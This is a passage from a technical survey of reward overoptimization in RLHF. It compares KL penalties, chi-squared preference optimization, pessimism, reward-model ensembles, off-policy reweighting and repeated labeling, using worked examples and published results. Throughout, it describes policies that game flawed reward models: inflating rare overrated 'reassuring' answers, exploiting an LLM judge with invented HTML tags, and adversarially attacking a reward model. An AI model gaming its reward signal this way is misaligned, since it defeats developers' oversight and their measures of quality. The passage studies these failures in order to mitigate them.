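The penalty raised the best win rate by 4 to 9 percentage points over early stopping alone. This result is not directly comparable with the older test, which compared gold reward at equal KL divergence. Tuning the penalty's strength also gave the penalized runs more chances to do well. And the algorithm made only one update per batch of responses, so PPO's limit on each update had no effect. An explicit penalty may matter more without that limit.

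A second experiment by Ackermann and colleagues contradicts the early-stopping account more directly. They trained models to summarize Reddit posts and periodically reset the reference policy to the current policy. In theory, this is equivalent to weakening the penalty. Each cycle multiplies the probabilities by another $e^{r_\phi/\beta}$, so after $i$ cycles the optimal policy is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{i r_\phi/\beta}$, which a single run with coefficient $\beta/i$ would also produce. In practice, no fixed $\beta$ matched the gold reward that a 1-billion-parameter model reached with resets. That model's win rate under the gold model was 78% with resets and 62% with the ordinary penalty. Resets also improved two of the other three models.

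The path that training takes therefore matters, as well as how far the policy moves. Ackermann and colleagues attribute the gain to flatness. When slightly different answers receive very different scores, the scores are probably wrong, so a policy at a sharp peak of proxy reward is likely to be exploiting an error. Long training between resets tends to settle in flatter regions. Gradient regularization favors these regions directly by penalizing the squared length of the gradient of average proxy reward, and it did best at every size in the table. Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that it could favor a region that is flat but wrong. This might happen with a reward model that overrates every form of reassurance.

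### Fewer labels, for a less ambitious target

The best theoretical argument for the penalty is that it reduces the number of labels a developer needs. Earlier analyses showed that a number of labels proportional to $1/\varepsilon^2$ is enough to come within $\varepsilon$ of the best achievable value of the penalized objective. *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF* (Zhao, Ye and colleagues, 2024) proves that a number proportional to $\eta/\varepsilon$, where $\eta = 1/\beta$, is enough when $\varepsilon$ is small, and that no method can improve on this rate in the worst case.

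Fewer labels are needed with a penalty because it makes the policy respond smoothly to the scores. A tiny scoring error then shifts the probabilities only slightly, and slight shifts away from an optimum lower the objective very little, so the loss is at most about $\eta$ times the average squared error. Without a penalty, the same error can switch the policy entirely from one answer to another, so the loss can be proportional to the error itself. The squared error is inversely proportional to the number of labels, whereas the error is inversely proportional only to the square root of that number.

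If $\beta = 0.1$, then $\eta = 10$. For $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the penalized rate gives 1,000 and the older one gives 10,000. For $\varepsilon = 0.001$, they give 10,000 and 1,000,000. The penalized rate's advantage disappears once $\varepsilon$ is as large as $\beta$. These figures show proportions, not label counts, because they omit several factors, including one that grows exponentially with the range of the rewards.

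To achieve this rate, Zhao and colleagues collect labels in two stages:

1. People compare pairs of responses from the reference policy. The developer fits a reward model and computes the optimal penalized policy for it.
2. People compare pairs of responses from that intermediate policy. The developer refits the reward model on all the labels and computes the final policy.

People must label enough of the reference policy's responses to bring every score within about $\beta$ of the truth. The intermediate policy will then produce each response that the final policy favors, and do so often enough for people to label it. The number of reference-policy labels needed is proportional to $\eta^2 D^2$, where $D^2$ measures how much larger the squared error on a single response can be than the average on reference-policy responses. With $\eta = 10$ and $D^2 = 100$, that is 10,000 in the same rough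 units, or ten times what the intermediate policy's responses require at $\varepsilon = 0.01$. Doubling $\beta$ would cut the number of labels needed to a quarter for the reference policy and to half for the intermediate policy.

The intermediate policy's outputs need fresh, on-policy labels. So this theorem shows that a strong penalty reduces how many fresh labels the developer needs, not that it can replace them. In a small simulation with five possible responses, Zhao and colleagues found that splitting the labels equally between the reference and intermediate policies gave a much smaller error than using them all on the reference policy.

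The guarantee is also limited because it concerns the best *penalized* policy, which may be much worse than the best policy. In the three-answer example, always giving the careful answer would earn an average gold reward of 0.3. Even if the developer bought unlimited labels and learned the gold rewards exactly, the best penalized policy with $\beta = 0.2$ would give the careful answer only a third of the time and earn 0.10. With $\beta = 0.1$ it would earn 0.21. Coming within 0.01 of the best penalized policy therefore means little at $\beta = 0.2$, because that policy earns 0.2 less than is possible.

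A smaller $\beta$ moves the target closer to the best policy but undoes the reduction in required data. The penalized optimum falls short of the best policy's reward by at most $\beta$ times that policy's KL divergence from the reference. Here the best policy always gives the careful answer, and its divergence is 2.3 nats. This bound guarantees a shortfall below 0.01 only if $\beta$ is below about 0.0043. At that value, $\eta/\varepsilon$ is about 23,000, while $1/\varepsilon^2$ is only 10,000. The theory therefore supports a strong penalty when the reference policy is already nearly good enough, but it is of little use when the developer needs a large improvement.

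### Small divergence with very large errors

*Catastrophic Goodhart* shows that a small KL divergence does not guarantee that reward errors are small. Its argument concerns heavy-tailed rewards, for which the probability of a score above $t$ falls more slowly than any exponential as $t$ grows. Write $\bar F(t)$ for that probability under the reference policy. Now construct a new policy that exceeds $t$ with probability $c/t$, and leave the relative probabilities on each side of $t$ unchanged. The new policy moves a probability of about $c/t$ to scores above $t$, so the average score rises by at least about $c$. The cost is approximately

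$$\mathrm{KL} \approx \frac{c}{t}\,\log\frac{c/t}{\bar F(t)}$$

With a heavy tail, the logarithm grows more slowly than $t$, so the cost shrinks to zero as $t$ increases. For example, let $\bar F(t) = 1/t^3$ and $c = 10$:

| Threshold $t$ | How often the reference policy exceeds it | How often the new policy exceeds it | Rise in average proxy reward | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in a billion | 1 in 100 | about 10 or more | 0.15 nats |
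| 1,000,000 | 1 in a billion billion | 1 in 100,000 | about 10 or more | 0.0003 nats |

For normally distributed scores with a standard deviation of one, the same rise would require a KL divergence of at least 50 nats. If the extreme scores are errors, the new policy gains nothing in gold reward. It behaves like the reference policy almost all the time but occasionally produces a response that the reward model greatly overrates. An audit of 1,000 outputs from the policy in the last row would contain none of these responses 99% of the time.

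The theorem proves that such policies exist, but not that training will find them. *Catastrophic Goodhart* notes that the outcome depends on how training proceeds, and the reward and the divergence may well grow together. It considers the failure more likely when a developer caps the divergence or adjusts $\beta$ to hit a target. Once the policy reaches the allowed divergence, it can still raise the proxy reward by making its rare exploits more extreme, and it can stay within the limit by giving up ordinary quality.

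The paper also tested two actual reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. Scores for 16,000 responses from a chat model looked approximately normal, as did the smaller model's scores for random tokens. The larger model's scores for random tokens were ambiguous. A search for high-scoring token sequences found nothing worth exploiting. A policy that produced the best one 1% of the time would gain only about 0.026 points of reward for 13.35 nats of KL divergence. These results are reassuring about those two models, although no search can cover all possible sequences.

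Light tails do not make a KL limit safe, because errors can also depend on quality. *Catastrophic Goodhart* gives an example in which true quality is normally distributed, and only responses within one standard deviation of average receive noisy scores. The noise is zero on average and has a standard deviation of two. The highest scores then come from mediocre responses with lucky errors. True quality can never climb past one standard deviation, however strongly the developer selects for the score. (The paper puts the limit at zero, but responses near the upper edge of the noisy range need the least luck, so the limit is one.)

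In *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) created heavy tails by raising proxy scores to the 6th, 8th or 10th power and keeping the sign. This left the ranking of responses unchanged but made extreme scores enormous. Gold reward rose and then collapsed under a KL penalty, but it was much steadier under Rényi penalties, which penalize large increases in a response's probability more severely and include a close relative of the chi-squared penalty. The comparison somewhat favors the Rényi penalties because they are never smaller than the KL penalty for the same policy, and Zhang and colleagues used the same coefficient for both.

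They also trained a policy to attack an unmodified 8-billion-parameter reward model through its input tokens. Under the KL penalty, the attacked model's scores kept rising while an independent reward model's scores rose and then fell. The score distribution developed a heavier upper tail than a normal distribution, but this does not prove that it was heavy-tailed in the strict sense. Still, the result shows that a reward model can look safer on ordinary samples than it is under adversarial optimization.

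For safety, a KL limit has a more basic weakness, whatever the shape of the rewards, because it constrains an average. A policy can raise the probability of a dangerous response from one in a million to one in a hundred while adding only 0.08 nats of KL divergence. Developers usually average over prompts too, so moving the policy by 100 nats on one prompt in ten thousand adds just 0.01 nats to the average. A developer should not treat a low KL divergence as evidence that rare, serious failures are absent.

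Bounding the scores gives firmer protection. *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (2026), a study of image generation, applies a known result that, for rewards of 0 or 1, the penalized optimum makes no output more than $e^{1/\beta}$ times as likely as the reference policy does. The same limit holds for any scores between 0 and 1, and it applies to every response to every prompt. It is about 22,000 for $\beta = 0.1$ and 148 for $\beta = 0.2$. Actual training may not reach the optimum, so the limit is only a guide. Clipping scores to bound them can also do harm where extremes matter. *Catastrophic Goodhart* gives the example of a trading agent that would have no reason to avoid huge losses if the developer clipped its rewards.

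### What a strong penalty costs

The KL penalty limits excellent responses in the same way as dangerous ones. Suppose the reference policy solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts, and the reward is 1 for a correct solution and 0 otherwise. The optimal policy solves it 69% of the time with $\beta = 0.1$ and 1.5% of the time with $\beta = 0.2$. At any $\beta$, the optimal policy cannot produce a solution that the reference policy never produces.

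The value of a KL penalty depends on how far the developer can trust the reward. Ackermann and colleagues trained models on school mathematics problems. When a rule checked the answers, adding the penalty lowered the 0.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 52.1% to 44.2% and left the 1.5-billion-parameter model's almost unchanged. When a small language model judged the answers instead, the models trained without the penalty learned to exploit it with excess brackets and invented HTML tags. The larger model's accuracy fell from 37.5% before training to 1.9% without the penalty, but rose to 55.5% with it. A developer with a reliable check can reasonably drop the penalty, as several laboratories have done for such tasks, but dropping it is much riskier for a developer who relies on 20,000 preference labels.

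A strong penalty also preserves the reference policy's faults. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) points out that any nonzero KL penalty creates a trade-off between average return (including the penalty) and the probability of bad outputs. Suppose the reference policy reveals private information in one answer in 1,000, and the reward model scores those answers one point lower than the rest. With $\beta = 0.1$, the optimal policy does so once in 22 million answers, or about once every three weeks for a service that gives a million answers a day. With $\beta = 0.2$, it does so once in about 148,000 answers, or about seven times a day. If the reward model never learned from the labels to score these answers lower, the service would leak private information in about 1,000 answers a day at either setting.

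## Pessimism and reuse of the labels already bought

A KL penalty with a given $\beta$ restrains a change equally whether 40 or 40,000 comparisons support it. To get more from the existing labels, a developer can restrain mainly the changes for which those labels give little evidence, or retrain the reward model on the same labels, giving most weight to the comparisons that resemble current outputs. How well either works depends on how far the policy has moved from the responses that people labeled.

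### Measuring coverage

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, measure this with a coverage coefficient,

$$C^{\pi} = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right]$$

which also averages over prompts and assumes that the labeled responses came from the reference policy. It is 1 for the reference policy itself and grows as a policy favors responses that people rarely labeled. It is also the square of the coverage factor in Tang and colleagues' bound, so the reward model's typical error on labeled responses can grow by a factor of up to $\sqrt{C^\pi}$ on the policy's own responses.

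In the example where every answer is either plain or reassuring, the current policy gives reassuring answers 300 times as often as the reference policy and plain answers 0.7 times as often. Reassuring answers make up 30% of its output, so its coverage coefficient is $0.3 \times 300 + 0.7 \times 0.7 \approx 90$.

| Policy | Reassuring answers | Coverage coefficient | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
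| Reference policy | 0.1% | 1 | 0 |
| Optimal policy with a KL penalty, β = 0.2 | 2% | 1.35 | 0.04 nats |
| Current policy | 30% | 90 | 1.5 nats |
| Always reassuring | 100% | 1,000 | 6.9 nats |

For a policy that always gives one answer, the coefficient is one over that answer's reference probability, while the KL divergence is only the logarithm of that number. The coefficient therefore grows much faster as the answer becomes rarer. But it is still an average, so a policy that always reassures on one prompt in ten thousand and otherwise copies the reference policy has a coefficient of 1.1.

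### Why trusting the estimates takes more data

Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, explain the case for pessimism with a simple example in which a learner estimates the average reward of each option from data and then chooses one. A learner that trusts its estimates picks the option with the highest estimate. It can choose badly if any option looks good by luck, so it needs enough data on all of them.

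Suppose careful answers are worth 0.3 points more than plain ones, and the labels give an accurate estimate of this difference, with a standard error of 0.05. The labels also cover 50 rare styles of answer that are no better than plain ones, each with a standard error of 0.5. On average, the style with the highest estimate among the 50 will appear to be worth 1.1 points more than plain answers. A learner that trusts the estimates picks that style and gains nothing. A pessimistic learner that subtracts three standard errors scores that style at about −0.4 and careful answers at 0.15, so it picks careful answers and gains 0.3.

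The general argument takes one line. Let $R(a)$ be the true reward of option $a$ and $R^-(a)$ a lower bound on it. The learner picks the option $\hat a$ with the highest lower bound. For any other option $a^*$, as long as the bounds hold,

$$R(\hat a) \ge R^-(\hat a) \ge R^-(a^*), \qquad \text{so} \qquad R(a^*) - R(\hat a) \le R(a^*) - R^-(a^*)$$

The right-hand side depends only on how well the data pin down $a^*$. Uncertainty about the other options does no harm.

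The same holds for policies. The standard guarantees for a learner that treats its estimates as accurate depend on the largest coverage coefficient of any policy it might choose (all-policy coverage). A pessimistic learner's guarantee depends only on the coefficient of the policy it is compared with (single-policy coverage). If the reference policy gives careful answers 10% of the time, a policy that always gives them has a coefficient of 10. A policy that always reassures has a coefficient of 1,000. The number of labels needed for a given accuracy is proportional to the coefficient, so a non-pessimistic learner that might choose reassurance needs 100 times as many labels as a pessimistic one that only has to match the careful policy.

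Pessimism therefore finds a policy about as good as the best one that the labels cover, but it cannot find a better one that they don't cover. Suppose the ideal reply to a risky plan is a question that the reference policy asks once in 100,000 responses. The developer's 40,000 labeled responses probably contain no example of it, so a pessimistic learner has no reason to choose it. Someone would have to write or sample such replies and have people label them.

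In exchange, a pessimistic learner should never end up much worse than the reference policy, because the reference policy has a coefficient of 1, as Huang and colleagues point out. This guarantee covers average reward as the labelers judge it, so pessimism does not correct for labelers who consistently like bad advice.

### Subtracting a margin for doubt

Zhu and colleagues put this idea into practice for rewards that are a weighted sum of known features of the response. They fit the weights $\hat\theta$ to the comparisons, find the set of weights that the comparisons leave plausible, and score each policy by the least favorable weights in the set. This is the same as subtracting a margin:

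$$\hat J(\pi) = \hat\theta^{\top}(\phi_\pi - v) \;-\; \gamma\,\sqrt{(\phi_\pi - v)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(\phi_\pi - v)}$$

Here $\phi_\pi$ is the policy's average features, $v$ is the features of a baseline, $\gamma$ sets the confidence level, and $\Sigma$ grows as people compare more pairs that differ in the relevant features. A baseline is necessary because comparisons reveal only differences in reward.

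With one feature, the margin is an ordinary confidence interval. About 40 of the developer's comparisons pair a reassuring answer with a plain one. If the reassuring answer won 26 of them, its estimated advantage is $\log(26/14) = 0.62$ points, with a standard error of 0.33. The 95% interval runs from −0.03 to 1.27. A pessimistic developer uses the lower end, −0.03, so training no longer favors reassurance.

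People may actually prefer reassurance, in which case this caution wastes an improvement, at least by the labelers' standards. A thousand comparisons of current outputs would include about 420 of the relevant kind. If reassurance won 65% of those too, the interval from them alone would start at 0.42, and the pessimistic score would favor reassurance again. Pessimism is most wasteful when a few hundred fresh labels could settle the question.

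Huang and colleagues note that Zhu and colleagues' guarantee covers only policies with this linear form, so it does not apply directly to language models. A language model has billions of parameters, and nobody can calculate the exact set of plausible reward models for it.

### Chi-squared preference optimization

Huang and colleagues avoid the calculation by treating a low reference probability as a sign of uncertainty. Their method, chi-squared preference optimization (χPO), changes one line of DPO. Let $z = \pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ for a response. DPO treats $\beta \log z$ as the response's implicit reward, and χPO uses $\beta\,(z + \log z)$ instead:

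$$\mathcal{L}_{\chi\text{PO}}(\pi) = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,(z_w + \log z_w) - \beta\,(z_l + \log z_l)\big)\Big]$$

χPO also clips the difference inside $\sigma$ to a fixed range. For small $z$ the logarithm dominates and χPO behaves like DPO, but for large $z$ its implicit reward is much larger. With $\beta = 0.1$, a response that becomes 300 times as likely has an implicit reward of 0.57 points in DPO and 30.6 in χPO. Labels rarely support a 30-point advantage, so χPO does not raise a rare response that far.

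Equivalently, χPO maximizes reward minus $\beta$ times the sum of the KL divergence and the chi-squared divergence. The chi-squared divergence equals $(C^\pi - 1)/2$, so χPO penalizes poor coverage directly. This can matter a lot, as in the earlier example with three kinds of answer, where the reward model overrates only the rare reassuring one.

| Penalty | Plain | Careful | Reassuring | Average gold reward |
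|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL, β = 0.137 (the best choice) | 48.0% | 47.7% | 4.3% | 0.10 |
| KL, β = 0.02 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 100.0% | −1.00 |
| KL and chi-squared, β = 0.05 | 53.4% | 45.6% | 1.0% | 0.13 |
| KL and chi-squared, β = 0.02 | 3.2% | 94.5% | 2.4% | 0.26 |

The added penalty allows a small $\beta$, with which the policy gives careful answers most of the time without collapsing into reassurance. But this works here because the good answer was fairly common and the overrated one was rare. The penalty would suppress a rare answer just as strongly if it deserved its high score.

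The penalty also limits how much more likely any single response can become. For rewards between 0 and 1 and $\beta = 0.1$, the optimal policy under both of χPO's penalties together makes no response more than about 9 times as likely as the reference policy does. With the KL penalty alone, the limit is about 22,000 times. A dangerous response with a one-in-a-million probability under the reference policy could therefore reach about 2% with the KL penalty alone, but only about 9 in a million with both penalties.

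The formal guarantee compares the trained policy $\hat\pi$ with any policy $\pi^*$. If $J$ is average gold reward and $n$ the number of comparisons, then with probability at least $1 - \delta$ and up to a constant factor,

$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) \;\lesssim\; V e^{2R}\,\sqrt{\frac{C^{\pi^*} \log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}}$$

where $R$ is the range of the true rewards, $V$ limits the implicit rewards, and $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies that the model could represent. Only the coverage of $\pi^*$ appears. The theorem assumes that the model can represent the optimal penalized policy, and that the developer chose $\beta$ to suit $C^{\pi^*}$. Huang and colleagues say it is unclear how to make that choice from data. Without it, their bound contains $C^{\pi^*}$ instead of its square root, which for a coefficient of 10 makes the bound about three times as large.

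The theorem also assumes the Bradley-Terry model, which rules out circular preferences, where people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Huang and colleagues prove that if preferences can be circular, good coverage of the best policy is not enough for any method, however many labels the developer has.

Huang and colleagues illustrate the benefit with four responses and 1,000 comparisons. An ordinary response, worth 0.5, makes up half of all responses. Two rare responses, worth 1 and 0, each have a probability of one in 2,000. The fourth response makes up the rest and is worth 0. The chance that no comparison includes either rare response is about 14%. The reward model may then mistake the worthless rare response for the excellent one. No method can reliably find the excellent response in that case, but a good one should still match the ordinary response. If the reward model makes this mistake,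 DPO with $\beta = 0.07$ gives the worthless rare response half the time. At its best $\beta$, about 0.14, DPO falls 0.03 short of the ordinary response, while χPO with $\beta = 0.03$ falls only 0.004 short. Careful tuning therefore works fairly well for DPO in this simple case, but Huang and colleagues also describe a more elaborate case in which no $\beta$ works.

Their experiment points the same way. They trained a 1-billion-parameter model to summarize Reddit posts, and GPT-4o judged the summaries against a baseline.

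| β | Passes over the data | χPO win rate | DPO win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% | 50.3% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% | 3.4% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

At the standard setting (top row), the difference between DPO and χPO is within the margin of error. χPO does better when the developer trains for too long or sets $\beta$ too low. Some of this advantage is expected, because χPO adds a second penalty at the same $\beta$. The results support χPO as a safeguard for developers who cannot measure gold reward often enough to tune DPO well, but they do not show that it produces a better model from the same labels when tuning is good.

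### Disagreement among several reward models

A reference probability is a crude sign of uncertainty, because a reward model may score an unfamiliar response correctly. A developer can instead train an ensemble of several reward models and lower the score where they disagree. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) used either the lowest score in the ensemble or the average score minus a penalty for variance. With best-of-n sampling, this practically eliminated overoptimization and improved performance by up to 70%. With reinforcement learning, it reduced overoptimization, and adding a small KL penalty prevented it.

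In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) were more cautious about ensembles. They found that ensembles beat single reward models, especially when the members started from separately pretrained language models, but that policies could still exploit scoring errors shared by every member.

The developer's reassuring answers show how this happens. Five reward models that all train on the same 40 comparisons, 26 of which reassurance won, will probably all rate it about 0.6 points too high if that result was luck. Their disagreement mainly reflects their different starting points. Giving each model a different random resample of the comparisons would reveal the luck, because the estimates would then vary by about 0.33 points. If labelers truly favor reassurance, however, more members will only agree more firmly. (Developers can also use disagreement to choose which comparisons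 to label.)

### Whether a KL penalty makes pessimism unnecessary

Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* that a developer with a KL penalty can use the estimated rewards as they are. They prove that coming within $\varepsilon$ of the optimum takes a number of labels proportional to $1/\varepsilon$, the same order that earlier work achieved with pessimism. Their method also takes less computation because it needs no confidence bounds.

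The argument uses the earlier result that, when rewards lie between 0 and 1, the penalized optimum makes any response at most $e^{1/\beta}$ times as likely as the reference policy does. Labels on reference-policy responses therefore give some coverage of every policy that could be optimal, so the trusting learner automatically has all-policy coverage.

The difficulty is the size of $e^{1/\beta}$. With $\eta = 1/\beta$ and labels on reference-policy responses, the theorem for Bradley-Terry preferences requires

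$$n \ge \frac{6\,\eta\, e^{2\eta + 1} \log(N/\delta)}{\varepsilon}$$

where $N$ is the number of candidate reward functions, one of which must be exactly right. Take 1,000 candidates, $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and 95% confidence. With $\beta = 1$, the formula gives about 120,000 comparisons. With $\beta = 0.2$ it gives 1.8 billion, and with $\beta = 0.1$, 78 trillion. These numbers are sufficient, and real training may need far fewer. But the theorem offers useful assurance only when the penalty is so strong that the policy can hardly change. At $\beta = 1$, no response can become more than 2.7 times as likely.

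Wu and colleagues also measure success by the penalized objective, whereas Huang and colleagues use reward alone. As the three-answer example showed, the best penalized policy can be much worse than the best policy. The different measures of success also explain how Wu and colleagues can extend their result to circular preferences, for which Huang and colleagues proved that coverage of the best policy is not enough.

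Their simulations used $\beta = 1$ and six possible responses, and the learner collected labels as it went. They compared using the estimates unchanged to using optimism, which raises the scores of uncertain responses so that the learner tries them. The results therefore don't test whether pessimism helps with a fixed dataset. A developer who keeps a strong penalty can reasonably skip pessimism, but one who weakens the penalty to get a larger improvement has more reason to use it.

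### Reweighting the old comparisons

Pessimism adds caution but leaves the estimated rewards unchanged. Ackermann and colleagues try to improve the estimates with off-policy corrected reward modeling. A reward model with limited capacity cannot be accurate everywhere, so fitting it to the reference policy's responses can leave it inaccurate on the current policy's, even with unlimited labels. They refit it using the weight $w$ given earlier, the ratio of a pair's probability under the current policy to its probability under the reference policy. With enough data, the refitted model becomes the best one available for the current policy.

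How much data is enough depends on the largest possible weight, $W$. With probability at least $1 - \delta$, the refitted model's loss on the current policy's responses exceeds the best achievable loss by at most

$$4W\,\mathfrak{R}_n + W\,\ell_{\max}\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}\log\frac{2}{\delta}}$$

where $\mathfrak{R}_n$ measures how easily the reward model can fit random noise in $n$ comparisons, and $\ell_{\max}$ is the largest possible loss on one comparison. Since the error grows with $W/\sqrt{n}$, doubling the largest weight quadruples the number of labels needed. With the developer's 20,000 comparisons, 95% confidence and the earlier weight of 210 for a reassuring answer against a plain one, the second term alone is four times the largest possible loss, so the bound guarantees nothing.

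The effective sample size gives a more practical measure. It is the number of equally weighted comparisons that would be about as informative:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

The developer has about 40 comparisons between a reassuring answer and a plain one, and 19,960 between two plain answers. Probably none compares two reassuring answers, so reweighting cannot represent such pairs.

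| Reassuring answers in current output | Effective sample size | Share of current pairs with two reassuring answers |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 11,800 | 0.04% |
| 10% | 1,160 | 1% |
| 30% | 187 | 9% |
| 90% | 45 | 81% |

At 2%, reweighting still uses most of the data. At 30%, the developer is relying on the equivalent of 187 comparisons.

Real answers vary in many more ways, and the weights multiply across all their words. In large samples, the effective sample size is about $n/C^2$, where $C$ is the current policy's coverage coefficient. If the log-ratios of the two policies' probabilities are roughly normally distributed, a KL divergence of $K$ nats gives $C = e^{2K}$, so

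$$n_{\text{eff}} \approx n\,e^{-4K}$$

Once the policy has moved 1 nat, 20,000 comparisons have an effective sample size of about 370, and at 2 nats about 7. Ten times as many labels would let the policy move only 0.6 nats farther with the same effective sample size. Exact reweighting can therefore replace fresh labels only near the start of training.

Ackermann and colleagues deal with this by raising the weights to the power 0.001 in all their main language-model experiments. A comparison with an exact weight of $e^{100}$ then counts about 1.1 times as much as one with a weight of 1. This keeps nearly all the data in use but removes most of the correction that the theorem describes.

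Their full method still produced substantial gains. They labeled about 280,000 pairs with an 8-billion-parameter gold reward model. After every 100,000 training samples, they refitted the proxy and continued from the current policy. On summarization, the win rate of a 1-billion-parameter model rose from 62.9% with standard reinforcement learning to 73.6%, averaged over three runs. Three other models, each run once, gained between 9 and 28 percentage points. On short chatbot tasks, the gains were only about 3 points. When GPT-4.1 Nano supplied the preferences and judged the summaries, the win rate rose from 57.0% to 70.4%.

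Much of this may have little to do with reweighting. At each refit, the method also resets the reference policy for the KL penalty to the current policy, which helped on its own in the experiments on gradient regularization. Ackermann and colleagues separated the two effects in a single run:

| Training of the 1-billion-parameter summarizer | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Standard reinforcement learning | 59.6% |
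| Resetting the KL reference only | 67.5% |
| Full method, two stages | 68.6% |
| Full method, three stages | 71.7% |

Resetting the reference accounts for about two thirds of the total gain. The rest is 1 to 4 points, and results for the same method varied by 2 or 3 points from run to run. The ablations also omit a reward model refitted with equal weights, which would show whether the weights matter.

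The method is quick to try, since training took 19% longer than standard reinforcement learning, while buying labels would take weeks. But the developer needs to know how likely the reference policy was to produce each labeled response, which rules out most bought or borrowed datasets. With few labels, DPO did better than either form of reinforcement learning, so a developer with only 20,000 comparisons may not see the same gains.

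### Adapting the reward model without new judgments

R2M, the method in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026), updates the reward model throughout training. It lets the reward model use the policy's hidden states, the internal numbers the policy computes as it processes a response. After each training step, R2M updates only the small part of the reward model that uses these hidden states. The updates require no human labeling because, for each prompt, R2M treats the response that the reward model scored highest as the winner and the one it scored lowest as the loser.

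With an 8-billion-parameter LLaMA 3 policy, R2M raised the win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a test of chat quality, from 30.2% to 38.2%. Training the reward model further on existing preference pairs raised the win rate only to 32.2%, though the reward model had already been trained extensively. When Huang, Xia and colleagues replaced the hidden states with random noise, the win rate fell to 26.4%, so the hidden states seem to carry useful information. R2M also raised the reward model's accuracy on held-out preference pairs from 72.3% to 78.6%.

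R2M's approach is nearly the opposite of pessimism. Its training loss includes a term that widens the differences between scores, which makes the reward model more confident in its own rankings. If the model already scores reassuring answers too high, it will tend to label them as winners, and training on those labels will inflate their scores further. Better accuracy on held-out pairs would not reveal this if few of those pairs contained a reassuring answer. A developer who uses R2M therefore still needs people to check some of the pairs the reward model has labeled.

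## Collecting labels on the model's current outputs

Pessimism and reweighting both rely on judgments that people made about the reference policy's responses. The developer can instead pay people to judge the current policy's responses. In each round, people compare pairs of these responses, and the developer trains a new reward model on their labels, with or without the old labels. The developer then trains a new policy against that reward model, starting from either the reference policy or the current one.

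In the developer's case, 1,000 such comparisons would include about 420 between a reassuring answer and a plain one, compared with about 40 in the old dataset. Suppose reassurance won 26 of the old 40 by luck and wins only 189 of the new 420. In the pooled labels, it wins 215 of 460, so its estimated advantage drops from 0.62 points to −0.13. A policy retrained from the reference policy with $\beta = 0.1$ then gives reassuring answers about 0.03% of the time instead of nearly 30%.

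Ackermann and colleagues showed in their analysis of distribution shift that more labels of the old kind might never achieve this. Each new reward model also becomes outdated as the retrained policy moves away from the responses people just labeled, so developers repeat the process.

Timing also matters, because random pairs yield fewer useful comparisons as the model's answers become more alike. When 30% of answers are reassuring, 42% of random pairs contain one reassuring answer and one that isn't. When 99% are reassuring, only about 2% of pairs contain both kinds, so 1,000 labels include about 20 useful comparisons. In *Alignment Tampering* (2026), repeated rounds of training on pooled labels curbed a bias that earlier training had amplified, but also reduced the improvement in win rate.

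### What repeated rounds should add

Gao and colleagues used their reinforcement learning formula to predict the value of repeated rounds. Their fitted constants appear here as $\alpha_{\text{RL}}$ and $\beta_{\text{RL}}$, because $\beta$ alone is the penalty coefficient. As before, $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence, and one round that covers a distance $d$ gains $d(\alpha_{\text{RL}} - \beta_{\text{RL}} \log d)$. Now divide the same distance equally among $k$ rounds, each with a new reward model. Adding up their gains gives

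$$k \cdot \frac{d}{k}\left(\alpha_{\text{RL}} - \beta_{\text{RL}} \log \frac{d}{k}\right) = d\,(\alpha_{\text{RL}} - \beta_{\text{RL}} \log d) + \beta_{\text{RL}}\, d \log k$$

The first term on the right is the gain from a single round, so running $k$ rounds instead of one adds $\beta_{\text{RL}}\, d \log k$. Each doubling of the number of rounds adds $0.69\,\beta_{\text{RL}}\, d$.

In the earlier example with $\alpha_{\text{RL}} = 1$ and $\beta_{\text{RL}} = 0.4$, a single round peaks at 20 nats with a gain of 1.79. Covering the same distance in two rounds would gain 3.04, in four rounds 4.28, and in eight rounds 5.52. More rounds gain more because gold reward rises fastest at the start of a round, while the policy is still close to the labeled responses, and each new reward model begins a new round.

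The formula cannot hold for very large $k$, because the gain it predicts grows without limit. Gao and colleagues expect it to fail once each round covers too short a distance, but they don't know how short. They also note that repetition doesn't reduce the errors that $\alpha_{\text{RL}}$ captures, such as selecting responses that scored well by chance.

The derivation assumes that distances add up from round to round and that the two constants stay the same. The second assumption requires every reward model to be as good as the first, which in practice means collecting as many labels in every round as in the first. Eight rounds would then take 160,000 labels instead of 20,000, and each round would have to wait for its own labels to arrive. The second batch of 20,000 would add 1.24 to the gain, but each of the last four batches would add only 0.31.

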